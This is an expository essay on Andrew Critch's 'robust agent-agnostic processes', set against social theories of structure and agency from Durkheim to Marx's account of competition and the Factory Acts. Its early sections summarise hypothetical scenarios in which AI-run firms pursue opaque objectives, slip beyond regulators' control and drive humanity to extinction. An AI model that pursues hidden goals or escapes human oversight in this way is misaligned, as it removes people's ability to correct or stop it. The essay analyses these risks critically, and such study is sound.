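# Robust agent-agnostic processes and theories of structure and agency in social science

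## What a robust agent-agnostic process is, and the question of structure and agency

A robust agent-agnostic process is a social process that tends to reach the same outcome despite disturbances and regardless of which people, organisations or AI systems carry out its steps. The AI researcher Andrew Critch introduced the term in 2021. Most research on AI catastrophe had concentrated on a single advanced system with the wrong goals. Critch wanted a name for a different danger, in which many firms and machines together bring about human extinction, though no single one of them is the cause. His main example is the pressure on competing firms to produce more and to work faster.

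Social scientists have argued about processes of this sort since Karl Marx, mostly without AI in mind. They usually frame the debate in terms of structure and agency. Structure means the lasting rules, relations and resources that shape what people and organisations can do, and how hard it is to do it. Agency means the capacity of people, alone or together, to act otherwise and to change the structure. A shopkeeper who opens on Sundays because the shop across the road does is responding to structure. If the town's shopkeepers campaign for a law on opening hours, they are exercising agency.

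### The walk to the restaurant

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, begins with a group of people walking to a restaurant. Suppose something distracts one walker, who wanders off. The others keep heading for the restaurant, and the straggler takes steps to rejoin them. This is robustness: the process recovers from a disturbance. The order of the walkers also changes along the way. People at the front take more responsibility for choosing the path, and people at the back mostly follow. "Leader" and "follower" are roles, meaning positions in a process that different agents can fill, and the group arrives whoever happens to fill them. This is agent-agnosticism. (An agent, here, is any person, organisation or AI system that chooses among actions.)

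A process can be robust or agent-agnostic without being both. A line of people passing buckets to a fire is agent-agnostic, since almost anyone can take any place in it, but it isn't robust, because the water stops if one person walks away. A company whose founder personally repairs every setback is robust to one shock after another, but it isn't agent-agnostic, because its recovery depends on the founder staying.

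Both properties also come in degrees. Critch writes only that the roles are "somewhat agnostic" about who fills them, and he wonders whether "resilient" would be a better word than "robust". If only one walker knows the address, the group cannot put just anyone at the front. The walkers also only trade places with each other, which is a much milder change than bringing in strangers or machines.

Critch concludes from the example that it is sometimes easier to keep one person away from the restaurant by persuading the whole group not to go than by persuading only that person, who would have to break with a plan everyone else still holds. He suspects that some paths to extinction are similar. Aligning one AI system (getting it to pursue what people intend) or shutting down one company might not stop the process, and might even be harder than changing the structure they operate in.

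The walk is an easy case, though, because the walkers share a plan. The straggler hurries back to have dinner with the others. Competing firms share no such plan, so if their behaviour converges, something other than agreement must cause it.

### The production web

Critch's central story supplies a candidate. AI researchers publish a method that lets software analyse a company's cash flows and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff, and they automate most of their own work. Companies that hold back fall behind. The most automated companies close deals faster, and those in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade among themselves and with robotic factories that can build almost anything. Eventually this "production web" needs nothing from companies outside it. It supplies people with so many cheap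 goods that it is hard to argue in court that the companies do any harm, and regulators lose track of how they operate. The software's real objectives are opaque, left over from its early training on productive business practices. By the time people agree that these objectives are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

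He then tells the story again with the parts reassigned.

| | Managers first | Engineers first | Banks adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First work to disappear | Management | Software engineering | Management |
| Handling of money | Companies abandon slow, human-run banks for digital currencies | As in "managers first" | Some banks automate themselves and win the companies' business |
| Governments | Auditors find no paper trail to follow | As in "managers first" | Regulators demand detailed reports; countries with looser rules boom, and strict ones relax their rules or lose significance |
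| End | Human extinction | Human extinction | Human extinction |

The order of events and the actors vary between versions of Critch's story, but in each one competition drives a shift toward more automation and less human control. He argues that it doesn't matter how or when banks and governments fall behind, as long as they eventually do. In a fourth, much faster version, trading programs that no human manages take the role of the companies, and people lose control within roughly two years.

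These variants illustrate what agent-agnosticism means, but they are not evidence that real economies have the property, because Critch wrote all four and gave them the same ending. He infers only that a reader who finds the stories easy enough to imagine probably finds the market forces behind them fairly realistic.

Two years later, Critch and Russell (2023) reworked the story in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI, and broke its mechanism into steps. People adopt AI while it helps them. Control then passes to the machines because firms automate internally to work faster and prefer to deal with other automated firms, since those deals close sooner. People fail to agree on when or how much to slow down. Once the automated firms can supply and buy from each other, neither production nor consumption gives them a reason to protect human beings, and they eventually do harm.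 The preference for automated partners is the important addition, because each firm that automates gives its trading partners another reason to automate.

### What keeps the process on course

Critch argues that a robust process probably has a control loop behind it. A control loop is feedback that pushes a process back on course when something disturbs it, as a thermostat does when someone opens a window. In the production web, competition has this role. In the 2023 version, some companies decide on principle to keep their human staff, and they fall behind because they cannot match the prices of automated rivals. Such a company can automate, or it can fail and leave its customers to those rivals, and the automated share of the economy rises in both cases. Similarly, banks may automate themselves or automated newcomers may displace them, and either way software ends up managing the money.

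This makes the concept useful for prediction. Someone who has correctly identified the loop can foresee the broad result without knowing which firms will take which steps, or in what order. A reformer can also use the concept to see where to intervene.

Real competition may not be that strict. A reviewer commenting on Critch's post called it one of the most important ever written on the subject, but found its assumption of efficiency unconvincing because large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may turn against a company that automates. The reviewer expected that more work on the scenarios could deal with most of this. Perhaps it could, but the objection is central to the concept, because a market with little competitive pressure is a weak control loop, and a company with loyal customers or no serious rivals can keep its human managers for decades. Competition alone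 also does not determine the direction in which it drives firms, since policy research on AI companies that Critch himself cites found historical precedents for races to the top and to the middle as well as to the bottom.

A process can have nobody in charge of it and still not be robust. Critch and Russell offer the "flash crash" of 2010 as a real case of harm for which no one was primarily responsible. Stock-trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market in minutes. People then intervened and reversed the damage, whereas in the production web every attempt at reversal fails.

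Critch declines to call a process with a control loop an agent, because he thinks doing so would confuse more than it helps. For readers who insist, he suggests that a process running on a set of "host" agents could itself count as an agent if its boundary with the world cut across theirs and it tended to keep working when someone interfered with one of the hosts. But he advises against reading the post that way. He argues that people who tell stories about the future choose the characters first, and so overlook feedbacks that are not located in any one character. Competition, for example, consists of customers picking the cheaper product and managers noticing, without an overall plan.

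A robust agent-agnostic process is not harmful by definition. Critch endorses a proposal for market-like competition among providers of AI regulation, which he sees as an attempt to create a protective process of this kind. He also admires the self-correcting routines of what researchers call high-reliability organisations.

### Two explanations and two remedies

Critch contrasts two explanations that could be given if one of the stories came true. The agent-focused explanation is that the combined behaviour of many agents destroyed humanity, with each playing a significant part and none primarily responsible. The agent-agnostic explanation is that competitive pressure to produce led to processes that gradually excluded humans from controlling the world, and finally from existing in it.

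Critch does not regard the agent-focused and agent-agnostic explanations as rivals, any more than chemistry and biology are rival descriptions of the human body, but they suggest different remedies. The agent-focused explanation suggests making sure that all agents have strong preferences against the marginalisation and extinction of humans. The agent-agnostic explanation suggests reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introducing demonstrably more cooperative ways of interacting. Critch thinks both remedies are valuable and arguably both necessary, and he concedes that nobody has yet worked out what level of pressure would be tolerable in any given industry. Another commenter on the post thought that the biggest problems do involve agency and that the post distracts from them.

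If the agent-focused remedy would work, then the process does depend on what its agents are like, and is "agnostic" only within limits. The process would survive the conversion of one firm, or of ten, because their competitors would take over their business, but not the conversion of all firms at once. The claim that "it does not matter who carries out the steps" therefore applies only to some range of replacements, and Critch does not say how wide that range is.

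Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch develop the concept, read it somewhat differently in the discussion of the post. Writing as tkgilbert, he applied the term to settings in which roles, such as producer and consumer in a market, explain the major decisions better than particular agents do. In his view, an analyst of such a setting should ask whether there are monopolies, where regulation fits in, whether the regulated firms are likely to capture their regulators, and whether unions exist. He thought the answers would explain more than studying what particular firms may or may not do. He also thought particular forms of market failure were the most likely route to catastrophe with many actors, and that they might call for new legal grounds for antitrust action against AI firms. This fits the production web, in which the companies sell goods so cheaply that they pass the prevailing legal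 test, which is whether consumers are worse off.

Critch's definition and Gilbert's gloss make different claims, though they are easy to confuse. Under Critch's definition, the outcome stays the same if the agents change. Gilbert's claim is about explanation, and it can hold even when outcomes vary a good deal. For example, the rules of a market may explain most of what its firms do, even though different firms would have produced a different outcome.

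### Structure and agency

Critch names several precursors to his idea. One is the 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", in which the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander asks who keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it, and answers with a demon, "Moloch", rather than a culprit. Another is structural risk, a term that Zwetsloot and Dafoe use in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) for harm that arises from how a technology shapes people's surroundings and incentives, even when nobody misuses it and nothing malfunctions. Critch objects that they pay little attention to the control loops that make such situations last.

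Zwetsloot and Dafoe explicitly borrow the contrast between structure and agency from social science and turn it into a test of whether changing one agent, such as a malicious user or a careless engineer, would reduce the danger. Analysts who worry about misuse or accidents expect that it would, while those with a structural perspective assume that in many situations the danger would stay much the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

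Their main example is the self-driving Uber car that killed someone in 2018. Commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared it would be oversensitive and make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. The case shows the pressure on these engineers, but not that others in their position would have done the same. Testing that would require several teams under similar pressure.

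Critch's second set of stories, about war, makes a similar comparison between people and machines. Two countries deter each other by threatening total retaliation. Automatic systems launch the response to a perceived attack in one version, and human officers do so under standing orders in the other. In both versions, a false alarm leads to annihilation. A better detector would make the disaster less likely, so it is fair to call it an accident, but the practice of answering threats with threats is also an essential cause.

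Philosophers of social science have more exact terms for some of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions*, an institution such as a government or a company consists at least of a set of roles with people in them. Tasks and the rules for performing them define each role, and the roles and their relations to one another make up the institution's structure. The same institution could have had different people in its roles. The US Supreme Court would still have been the Supreme Court if someone other than Brett Kavanaugh had joined it. But the character of influential people also affects an institution. For example, the British government during the Second World War reflected Winston Churchill's character to some extent.

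The two examples show that it is ambiguous to say a process outlasts its members. A court can survive the replacement of every judge while its rulings change completely. Its existence is agnostic about who the judges are, but its rulings depend on them. Critch needs the stronger claim that the outcome stays the same when the members change.

Agent-agnosticism also doesn't imply that anyone lacks agency. Each walker is free to go home, and each company in the production web could in principle refuse to automate, but one refusal alone cannot change where the process ends up. Agency in the fuller sense includes acting together, and Critch is more hopeful about that than his stories suggest, since he calls the problems in them tractable. He sees the structure of interactions as the place to intervene, and he connects this with sociologists' work on "fields", social arenas in which people's surroundings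 explain their conduct.

### Three questions for any theory of this kind

Social theorists have described capitalism, bureaucracy, law and custom as processes that outlast the people in them, but they do not all mean the same thing by this. Three questions help distinguish their claims.

The thing that persists may be an organisation, a rule, a distribution of power or, as in the production web, a direction of change. As the example of the court shows, evidence that one of these persists is not evidence that another does.

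Some feedback keeps each of these processes going. The walkers want to eat together, the companies stand to lose their customers, and the two countries fear each other. A theorist who cannot name any such feedback has observed that something has lasted but has not explained why it would recover from the next disturbance.

A process may be robust to some replacements of agents but not others. It might continue when members trade places or newcomers with the same training succeed them, but collapse when people with quite different aims take over. It might also survive the replacement of any one agent but not of all of them together. The production web adds the replacement of people by machines, which is also the change at issue in what later writers call gradual disempowerment. Most of the older theories took shape when only other humans could fill the roles.

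## Structuralism, structuration and field theory

Social theorists disagree about how much people shape the lasting social processes they take part in. Émile Durkheim and Louis Althusser gave them a small role. Anthony Giddens and Margaret Archer both looked for a middle position but disagreed about where it lies. Pierre Bourdieu and other theorists of social "fields" focused on the struggle for position. A school is a convenient test case for all these theories. Its pupils leave after a few years and its teachers after a few decades, yet lessons, examinations and grades continue much as before.

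### Durkheim's social facts

Durkheim, a French sociologist, wanted to establish that sociology had a subject matter of its own. In *What is a Social Fact?* (Durkheim, 1982), a chapter first published in the 1890s, he defines a social fact as a way of acting that can exert an external constraint on the individual. His examples include the duties of a husband or a citizen, the French language and the currency he uses to pay his debts. All of them existed before he did and would continue to exist if he stopped using them.

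Durkheim argues that people hardly notice the constraint of a social fact when they go along with it, but feel it as soon as they resist. Courts annul or punish unlawful acts. Neighbours laugh at someone who dresses oddly and keep their distance. Nobody forces a Frenchman to speak French to his compatriots, but no other language would work. An industrialist is free to use the previous century's methods, but he will certainly ruin himself. This last case closely resembles Critch's companies that decline to automate.

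These constraints work in different ways, which matters when looking for a control loop. A judge or a mocking neighbour has to notice the deviation and choose to respond. The industrialist's customers only have to buy from someone cheaper, and they may never have heard of him. Durkheim concedes that some innovators succeed, though all of them meet opposition.

Durkheim argues that anyone can check this definition by watching how adults bring up a child. They make the child eat and sleep at regular hours, then teach it obedience, manners and work, until habit makes the pressure unnecessary. Parents and teachers are "only the representatives and intermediaries" of the social environment. A new teacher would presumably pass on much the same things as the old one, so Durkheim could accept agent-agnosticism almost as Critch states it.

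Durkheim also makes a statistical argument. He reasons that the peculiarities of individual cases cancel out in a country's rates of marriage, birth or suicide, and that what remains expresses a state of the group. But a steady rate is weak evidence for a robust process, even though the people who marry this year are mostly not those who married last year. If a million people each decided independently whether to marry, with the same odds every year, the annual total would barely change, even without any collective force. A steady average in quiet years also doesn't show what would happen after a disturbance.

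### Althusser's process without a subject

In the early 1970s, the French Marxist philosopher Louis Althusser made the more sweeping claim that history is a process without a subject or goals. He was answering a fellow communist who had written that man makes history. Althusser pointed out that a carpenter makes a table from wood he did not make. But people would have to make history from earlier history, so on his opponent's view man must also have made the material he works with, which only God is supposed to be able to do.

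Althusser did not deny that people act. He held that they are subjects *in* history, acting in circumstances that past class struggles have produced, while neither humanity nor anyone else is the subject *of* it. In place of an author, history has a motor, which is class struggle. (Marx's account of competition, which binds capitalists whatever they want, describes a more specific feedback.)

In a 1970 essay, Althusser applied this outlook to schools. He thought they had replaced the Church as the main institution fitting people to their places under capitalism, releasing some children early as future workers and keeping others on to become technicians or managers. He apologised to the teachers who tried to turn their lessons against this, whom he considered heroes of a kind, but rare and up against a much stronger system.

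Althusser could therefore accept that a process is agent-agnostic, at least with respect to individual agents. Robustness fits his theory less well. He denied that history has either an author or a destination, whereas Critch's processes tend towards a particular outcome that nobody chose. Class struggle can push a school system in several directions, depending on who is winning. Plenty of processes, such as fashions and financial panics, have no subject, and most of them could have ended quite differently.

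### Giddens and the duality of structure

The British sociologist Anthony Giddens thought that theories of this kind treated social constraint as if it were a force of nature. In *The Constitution of Society*, Giddens (1984) defines structure as the rules and resources that people draw on when they act. It exists only in the practices in which people use it and in the memories that guide them, so he rejects the usual picture of structure as like the girders of a building, which stand whether or not anyone is inside. Structure is both the medium and the outcome of a practice, which Giddens calls the duality of structure.

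Language is his main example. English speakers use the rules of grammar in order to say something, and by speaking correctly they also help to maintain those rules, though they seldom think about this.

Giddens uses "rules" in a looser sense than the printed rules of a game. He borrows an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which one person writes down a series of numbers (1, 5, 11, 19, 29) and another works out how to continue it. The formula is n² + n − 1, but someone can continue the series without being able to state the formula, or recite the formula without understanding the series. Most social knowledge is practical, like the ability to continue the series. A teacher knows how long to wait for an answer and when a joke has gone too far, but might struggle to write either rule down.

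Resources are what people use to get things done or to get others to do them. A teacher can award grades, and a head teacher can withhold money. Pupils have resources too, since it is hard to teach a class that will not cooperate. Giddens holds that every form of dependence leaves subordinates some way of influencing their superiors. He argues that even someone who "has no choice" is still acting, unlike someone who blinks when a hand comes near their eye.

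If rules exist only in use, each use can change them. English speakers once addressed a friend as "thou", but over several generations most switched to "you", and the old rule lapsed without anyone repealing it. Giddens establishes that reproduction can always turn into change, but not that it often does. Most slips and novelties disappear, and the duality of structure does not explain why a few spread.

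Giddens's distinction between two kinds of feedback bears more directly on Critch. In a causal loop, the unintended consequences of people's actions become the conditions in which they act again. Children from poor families go to bad schools, take badly paid jobs and bring up their own children in poverty, though none of them intends to keep the cycle going. In reflexive self-regulation, strategically placed people gather information about such a cycle and try to steer it, either to keep things as they are or to change them. For example, a ministry might identify the cycle and move money to the worst schools. The competitive pressure in Critch's stories is a causal loop, and his regulators attempt reflexive self-regulation and fail.

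Giddens grants that a society does not depend on any particular individual, but he regards this as little more than a truism, since the society would vanish if all of its members did. He would object to the idea that the process runs by itself, because he insists that the predictability of social life is in many respects "made to happen" by people who have reasons for what they do. He adds that ordinary people can learn about any mechanism of social reproduction and build that knowledge into their conduct. On this view, describing a robust process could help to undo it, because the participants can read the description and act on it.

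But they may not be able to do much with what they read. A manager who understands why every firm is automating still loses customers by not automating. Giddens's point about knowledge applies more to the group than to its individual members.

### Archer's sequence

The British sociologist Margaret Archer thought that Giddens had merged structure and agency so thoroughly that nobody could study how they affect each other, an error she called "central conflation". The essay *Structure, Agency and the Internal Conversation* traces it to his refusal to treat structures as having properties that emerge from practices but differ from them.

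*Contributions to realist social theory*, an interview (Archer and Morgan, 2020), gives Archer's reasons for keeping structure and agency apart. Each has properties the other lacks, such as a school system's centralisation and people's ability to reflect on themselves. They also belong to different times, because a structure exists before the actions that transform it and the altered structure comes after them.

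Archer builds this into a repeating cycle. First, the existing structure conditions people by giving them positions, interests and something to fight over. Then they interact, with or against one another. In doing so they either reproduce the structure, which Archer calls morphostasis, or change it, which she calls morphogenesis, a term she took from the systems theorist Walter Buckley. The result is the starting point of the next cycle. People change along with the structure, because a new arrangement divides them into new groups with new interests.

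Archer worked this out by comparing the English and French school systems. In the mid-1960s both had the same components, such as schools, universities, teachers and textbooks, but France organised them centrally and England did not. English teachers could start changes themselves and outside groups could deal with schools directly, so reform came in small steps. In France most changes had to pass through national politics, and reform alternated between bursts of legislation and long halts, with outbreaks of direct action in between. To explain the difference, Archer traced the two systems back to the conflicts that produced them, and those conflicts back to the earlier situation that had given each party its aims. The churches, for instance, had owned schools and supplied teachers, and they continued to take part in the conflicts after losing control.

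The comparison is fairly good evidence that organisation matters independently of personnel, since similar people in similar roles produced different patterns of change. It cannot show that centralisation was the cause, because France and England differed in many other ways.

Her simpler example is a literacy campaign like Cuba's after the revolution. Suppose everyone who can read teaches one other person in each round. If 5 per cent of the population can read at the start, the campaign needs five rounds to reach everybody. If 25 per cent can, it needs two. The organisers did not choose the starting figure and cannot change it at will, though their work eventually removes its effect. Giddens has trouble fitting that figure into his theory, because the share of people who cannot read is not a rule that anyone follows or a resource that anyone draws on.

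Archer could accept that a robust agent-agnostic process exists for a limited period. In her theory, interests come with social positions, so a new occupant tends to inherit the previous one's reasons for acting. But she also holds that people in the same circumstances react differently, and that each cycle can change the conditions for the next. In her terms, the production web would be a series of changes in the same direction, with each newly automated firm adding to the pressure on the rest. Her account of these cycles allows for such a series but gives no reason to expect one.

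Some sociologists think even these middle positions give structure too large a role. In *Relational Thinking*, François Dépelteau (2008) groups Giddens, Archer and Bourdieu as "co-determinists", who he says add some agency to the older theories but still treat structures as "social things" outside the actors. The criticism fits Archer better than Giddens, who denies that structure is external to people.

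### Fields, incumbents and challengers

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu described a field as an arena in which people compete for something they all value, such as scientific reputation or a place at a leading university. He argued that their relative positions explain much of what they do. Position depends on "capital", which includes money but also qualifications, contacts and prestige. People also bring a "habitus", the lasting dispositions from their upbringing that make some actions feel natural.

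With Jean-Claude Passeron, Bourdieu argued that French schools rewarded ways of speaking and thinking that privileged children had already learned at home, and then treated the results as merit. Teachers did not have to favour anyone deliberately. Those who did well became teachers and examiners, and they looked for the same qualities in others. This control loop survives the retirement of any teacher, but it relies on successors shaped by similar schools. Archer, who worked with Bourdieu's research team in Paris for a time, objected that he had generalised from the French system to all systems and had left out the politics of education.

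In *What Is Field Theory?* (2003), the American sociologist John Levi Martin compared social fields with magnetic ones. A physicist can explain an iron filing's movement by its place in the field, without finding anything that pushed it. Similarly, a person's position among others can explain why some courses of action attract them and others repel them. The comparison also suggests a limit on agent-agnosticism, because a magnet does not move wood, and a prestigious prize does not attract someone who does not care about prestige.

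Neil Fligstein and Doug McAdam, in *A Theory of Fields* (2012), paid more attention to conflict. They divided the members of a field into incumbents, whose interests the rules tend to serve, and challengers, who usually follow the rules while waiting for an opening. Among schools, the incumbents might be old selective academies and the challengers new schools with unfamiliar methods. Incumbents have the resources and allies to restore order after most disturbances. Serious upheaval usually starts in a neighbouring field, as when universities change their admissions criteria and schools are no longer preparing pupils to meet them. Skilful organisers can then build a coalition around different rules.

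### Whether mechanisms cause fields

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch connects his idea with this literature in one sentence: "mechanisms cause fields, and fields cause RAAPs." Just before this, he describes avoiding dangerous processes as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested participants will produce a desired result. "Mechanisms" here therefore means rules of interaction, such as those of an auction.

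Rules can create or reshape a field. In 1992 the British government began publishing the examination results of secondary schools in England, which placed the schools in a national ranking. David Gillborn and Deborah Youdell studied two London schools later in the decade and found that teachers were concentrating their help on pupils just below the grade that counted in the ranking.

Agents also influence the structures they act within. When the US government designed its first auctions of radio spectrum in the early 1990s, telephone companies hired economists to argue for the rules that suited them. Fligstein and McAdam would expect this, since in their theory the rules are largely a settlement that incumbents won and still defend. Critch's sentence leaves out this influence, which is a serious omission for a reformer because the people with the most say over a new mechanism may be those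 who did best under the old one.

The second half of the sentence needs more correction. Fields can be settled or in turmoil, and only settled ones reliably return to their course. They usually return to a ranking with the same kinds of people or organisations on top. The production web instead keeps changing in the same direction, and it ruins any incumbent that fails to keep up. Critch's summary of the literature, that a field explains conduct by structure "rather than freedom or chance", also fits Martin better than Fligstein and McAdam, who give skilled organisers a large part in making and remaking fields.

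Researchers often infer a field from regularities in people's conduct. If they then cite the field as the cause of those regularities, their argument is circular. They can avoid this by measuring positions independently, for example by recording who holds which qualifications and who appoints whom, before predicting conduct.

Nikos Mouzelis contrasts Rom Harré, who held that only human agents have causal powers, with followers of Archer, who ascribe such powers to structures. Archer accepts that structures have effects only through people, but she denies that this makes people solely responsible for those effects. She compares people to the wires that bring electricity into a house, which are not solely responsible for the lights because they depend on generators and a grid.

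### The work of keeping a process going

Some experimental evidence supports Giddens's point that people make social order happen. The American sociologist Harold Garfinkel, whose work Giddens draws on, had students break small, unspoken rules of conversation. When an acquaintance asked one student how he was, the student asked whether the question was about his health, his finances or his state of mind. The acquaintance lost his temper and said he had only been trying to be polite. Conversation stays orderly partly because people notice such breaches and object.

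Schools need a great deal of such work. During a pay dispute in the mid-1980s, teachers in England stopped supervising lunch breaks and running after-school sports, duties many of them had regarded as voluntary. The timetable and the rules were still in force, but many schools had to send pupils home at midday.

This is compatible with agent-agnosticism, because the work can be indispensable while each worker is replaceable. Almost any English speaker would have bristled at Garfinkel's student, and any experienced teacher can supervise a lunch break. But such a process is vulnerable to people withholding the work together, even if they cannot affect it by leaving one at a time. Replacements must also know how to do the work. A newcomer who had never learned what "how are you?" means would not have noticed that anything was wrong.

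## Marx: competition compels capitalists whatever they want

In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx described an economic process that depends much less on its participants' support than conversations and school timetables do. A factory owner may dislike long hours or have no interest in new machines, but if his competitors adopt them and he does not, he loses his customers.

### The capitalist as a role

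In the preface, Marx says that he deals with individuals only as "personifications of economic categories". He means that he will explain only the conduct that follows from a person's position as a capitalist, landlord or worker. He adds that his approach gives less reason than any other to blame individuals for the social relations that formed them.

Marx writes that a miser's passion for wealth is a personal quirk, but that in a capitalist the same passion is the effect of a social mechanism in which he is one of the wheels. The sums needed to run a competitive business keep growing, so a capitalist has to expand his capital just to keep it.

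This doesn't require capitalists to be ascetics. Marx retells a 1795 account of Manchester in which the early manufacturers lived very plainly, and neighbours would gossip about one who served his guests a pint of foreign wine. By the last thirty years of the eighteenth century, luxury was common and trade was still expanding. Marx thought a show of wealth had become useful in business because it helped owners get credit. The story suggests that the expansion didn't depend on the manufacturers' thrift, though it doesn't prove that competition drove it.

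### How one manufacturer forces the rest

Marx illustrates this compulsion with an example in old British money, in which twelve pence (12d.) make a shilling (1s.). A twelve-hour working day produces 12 articles. Materials and wear on tools cost 6d. per article. The day's labour adds 6s. of new value, or 6d. per article, so each one sells for a shilling. The owner pays 5s. of the new value in wages and keeps the other 1s., which Marx calls surplus value.

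Then one manufacturer finds a way to make 24 articles in the same day. In Marx's theory the day's labour still adds only 6s., now spread over twice as many articles, so each is worth 9d. The manufacturer could keep charging a shilling, but he has to find buyers for twice the output, so he charges 10d. and undersells everyone else.

| | Articles a day | Price | Sales | Materials and tools | Wages | Left for the owner |
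|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the old method | 12 | 12d. | 12s. | 6s. | 5s. | 1s. |
| The innovator | 24 | 10d. | 20s. | 12s. | 5s. | 3s. |
| A rival who keeps the old method and matches the price | 12 | 10d. | 10s. | 6s. | 5s. | A loss of 1s. |
| Everyone uses the new method | 24 | 9d. | 18s. | 12s. | 5s. | 1s. |

Marx does not calculate the rival's loss, but it follows from his figures and explains why he speaks of a "coercive law of competition". The rival can lose money at the new price, lose customers at the old one, or adopt the new method. Once all manufacturers adopt it, the price falls to 9d. and the innovator's extra gain disappears. Every owner again gains a shilling a day, but from twice the output. None can return to the old method, since it would lose 2s. a day at 9d. The next improvement starts the sequence again.

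It makes no difference which manufacturer moves first, or why. Marx also describes a wider result that none of them intends. A manufacturer who cheapens something workers need, such as shirts, is only trying to sell more of it. But this lowers the cost of living, so wages can eventually fall too, which raises surplus value in every trade.

Most economists today reject the premise that labour time determines value, but the argument that competition compels capitalists doesn't depend on it. At a wage of 5s. a day, an article costs 11d. to make by the old method and 8½d. by the new one. Any price between the two gives the innovator a profit and imposes a loss on rivals who match it while still using the old method. The argument does require that rivals can copy the method, that buyers want the extra output, and that the owners don't agree to hold prices up. A patent or a cartel could stop the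 sequence at its second step.

### The potters' petition and the Factory Acts

Owners could also get more out of each worker by lengthening the day. Marx argued that overwork did not depend on the good or ill will of the individual capitalist, because free competition imposed it on all of them. Workers, too, were easy to replace. Marx quotes the colonial theorist Edward Gibbon Wakefield on people dying from overwork: "a frequent change of persons makes no alteration in the scene". When a factory inspector questioned men working 12 to 15 hours a day in the late 1840s, most said they would prefer ten hours for less pay. But if they refused the longer day, others would take their jobs.

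Some employers described their position in much the same way. Twenty-six firms with large potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned early in 1863 for a law to limit working hours for children and others. They deplored the existing conditions but thought it impossible to prevent them by "any scheme of agreement between the manufacturers".

The petition is useful evidence because it comes from the people under the alleged compulsion. It may also have been strategic, since large firms can often afford regulations that ruin smaller ones. Marx adds a later case in which employers did agree among themselves: when cotton became expensive, the mill owners of Blackburn agreed to shorten working hours for a fixed period, which ended around November 1871. The richest of them used the fall in production to expand at the expense of the small employers, who then urged their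 workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised money for the campaign.

Legislation eventually did what agreements had not, but it took decades. Parliament passed five labour laws between 1802 and 1833 without paying for anyone to enforce them. The Factory Act of 1833 limited working hours for children and teenagers in textile mills and introduced inspectors. Employers got round it with "relays", moving workers in and out of the mill all day so that inspectors couldn't tell how long anyone had worked. Manufacturers who obeyed the law complained to Parliament about competitors who did not. Later Acts extended the limits to women and, from 1848, set a ten-hour day for women and teenagers. In 1850 a high court ruled that the wording of the law allowed relays. Workers in Lancashire and Yorkshire held threatening meetings, and within months Parliament ended the relay system by setting the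 times of day between which women and teenagers could work.

The potteries came under the Factory Acts in 1864. Their owners had protested more loudly than anyone that the work could not stop at fixed hours, but according to Marx every "impossibility" had vanished within sixteen months. The manufacturers built better drying stoves and found a quicker way of preparing clay. Exports in 1865 were £138,628 above the average of the previous three years. One good year for exports makes it hard to maintain that the old hours were technically necessary, though it does not show that the Acts helped the trade.

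Owners kept competing under the new rules, but those who could no longer lengthen the working day bought more machinery and replaced muscle power with steam. Small workshops that could not afford this closed, and larger firms took their trade. The limit on hours therefore sped up mechanisation. This matters for anyone who hopes to regulate the production web, because limiting one way of competing makes the others more attractive.

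Marx also thought he had found where reform would stall. English doctors agreed that each worker needed at least 500 cubic feet of air, but enforcing this would have ruined thousands of small employers at once, so he concluded that it was impossible under capitalism. He was too pessimistic, since British capitalism survived the Factories Act of 1937, which required 400 cubic feet for each worker.

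Marx attributed the Acts to a long class struggle. Isolated workers could not resist, but together they could force through a law. They also had help from landowning Tories, who wanted revenge on the manufacturers for the repeal of the duties on imported corn. But Marx also called factory legislation as necessary a product of modern industry as cotton yarn. These claims are compatible if industry made some such struggle inevitable while its result depended on how well people fought it. Marx takes roughly this view in the preface, where he writes of tendencies that work with "iron necessity" but expects the coming changes to be more brutal or more humane depending on how far the working class has developed.

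### Who staffs the state

The fight over relays shows how much a law's enforcement can depend on who enforces it. Marx describes a cotton manufacturer named Eskrigge, who proposed a relay scheme that an inspector refused. A few months later another manufacturer, apparently a relative, came before the Stockport magistrates for using the same scheme. Three of the four magistrates were cotton manufacturers, and Eskrigge presided. They acquitted the man, and Eskrigge promptly introduced the scheme in his own mill.

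By contrast, changing the inspector made less difference than one might expect. In Scotland the inspector allowed relays, and they flourished. Relays also spread in Lancashire, where the inspector Leonard Horner brought ten prosecutions but the magistrates supported him in only one district. Taking the question away from mill owners did not help either, because the professional judges who decided the 1850 case also found for the manufacturers.

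Marxists debated this more generally a century later. In *The State in Capitalist Society* (1969), the British political scientist Ralph Miliband documented how far senior officials, judges and ministers shared the background and outlook of business owners. *State Theories* (Das, 1996) lists the more direct channels of influence that writers on this side of the debate have emphasised, in which capitalists sit in legislatures and on regulatory boards, advise ministers, draft bills and fund political parties.

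The Greek political theorist Nicos Poulantzas replied that all this was irrelevant, because the state served capital as a result of its place in a capitalist society and would do so whoever staffed it. It might even serve capital better with few capitalists in office, since it would be freer to override individual owners for the good of the whole class. The Factory Acts fit this idea quite well. Miliband objected that if structure determined so much, it would make no real difference whether fascists or liberals were in power.

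Poulantzas's position is an agent-agnostic claim about the state, but he was vague about what kept officials compliant. The reply that capitalism needs a compliant state is a functional explanation, a form of argument that Jon Elster attacked and G. A. Cohen defended. The American sociologist Fred Block suggested a more specific feedback mechanism in "The Ruling Class Does Not Rule", an essay reprinted in *Revising state theory* (Block, 1987). Governments need tax revenue and voters need jobs, and both depend on private investment. If owners lose confidence and each invests less to protect their own money, the government suffers even though no one conspired against it.

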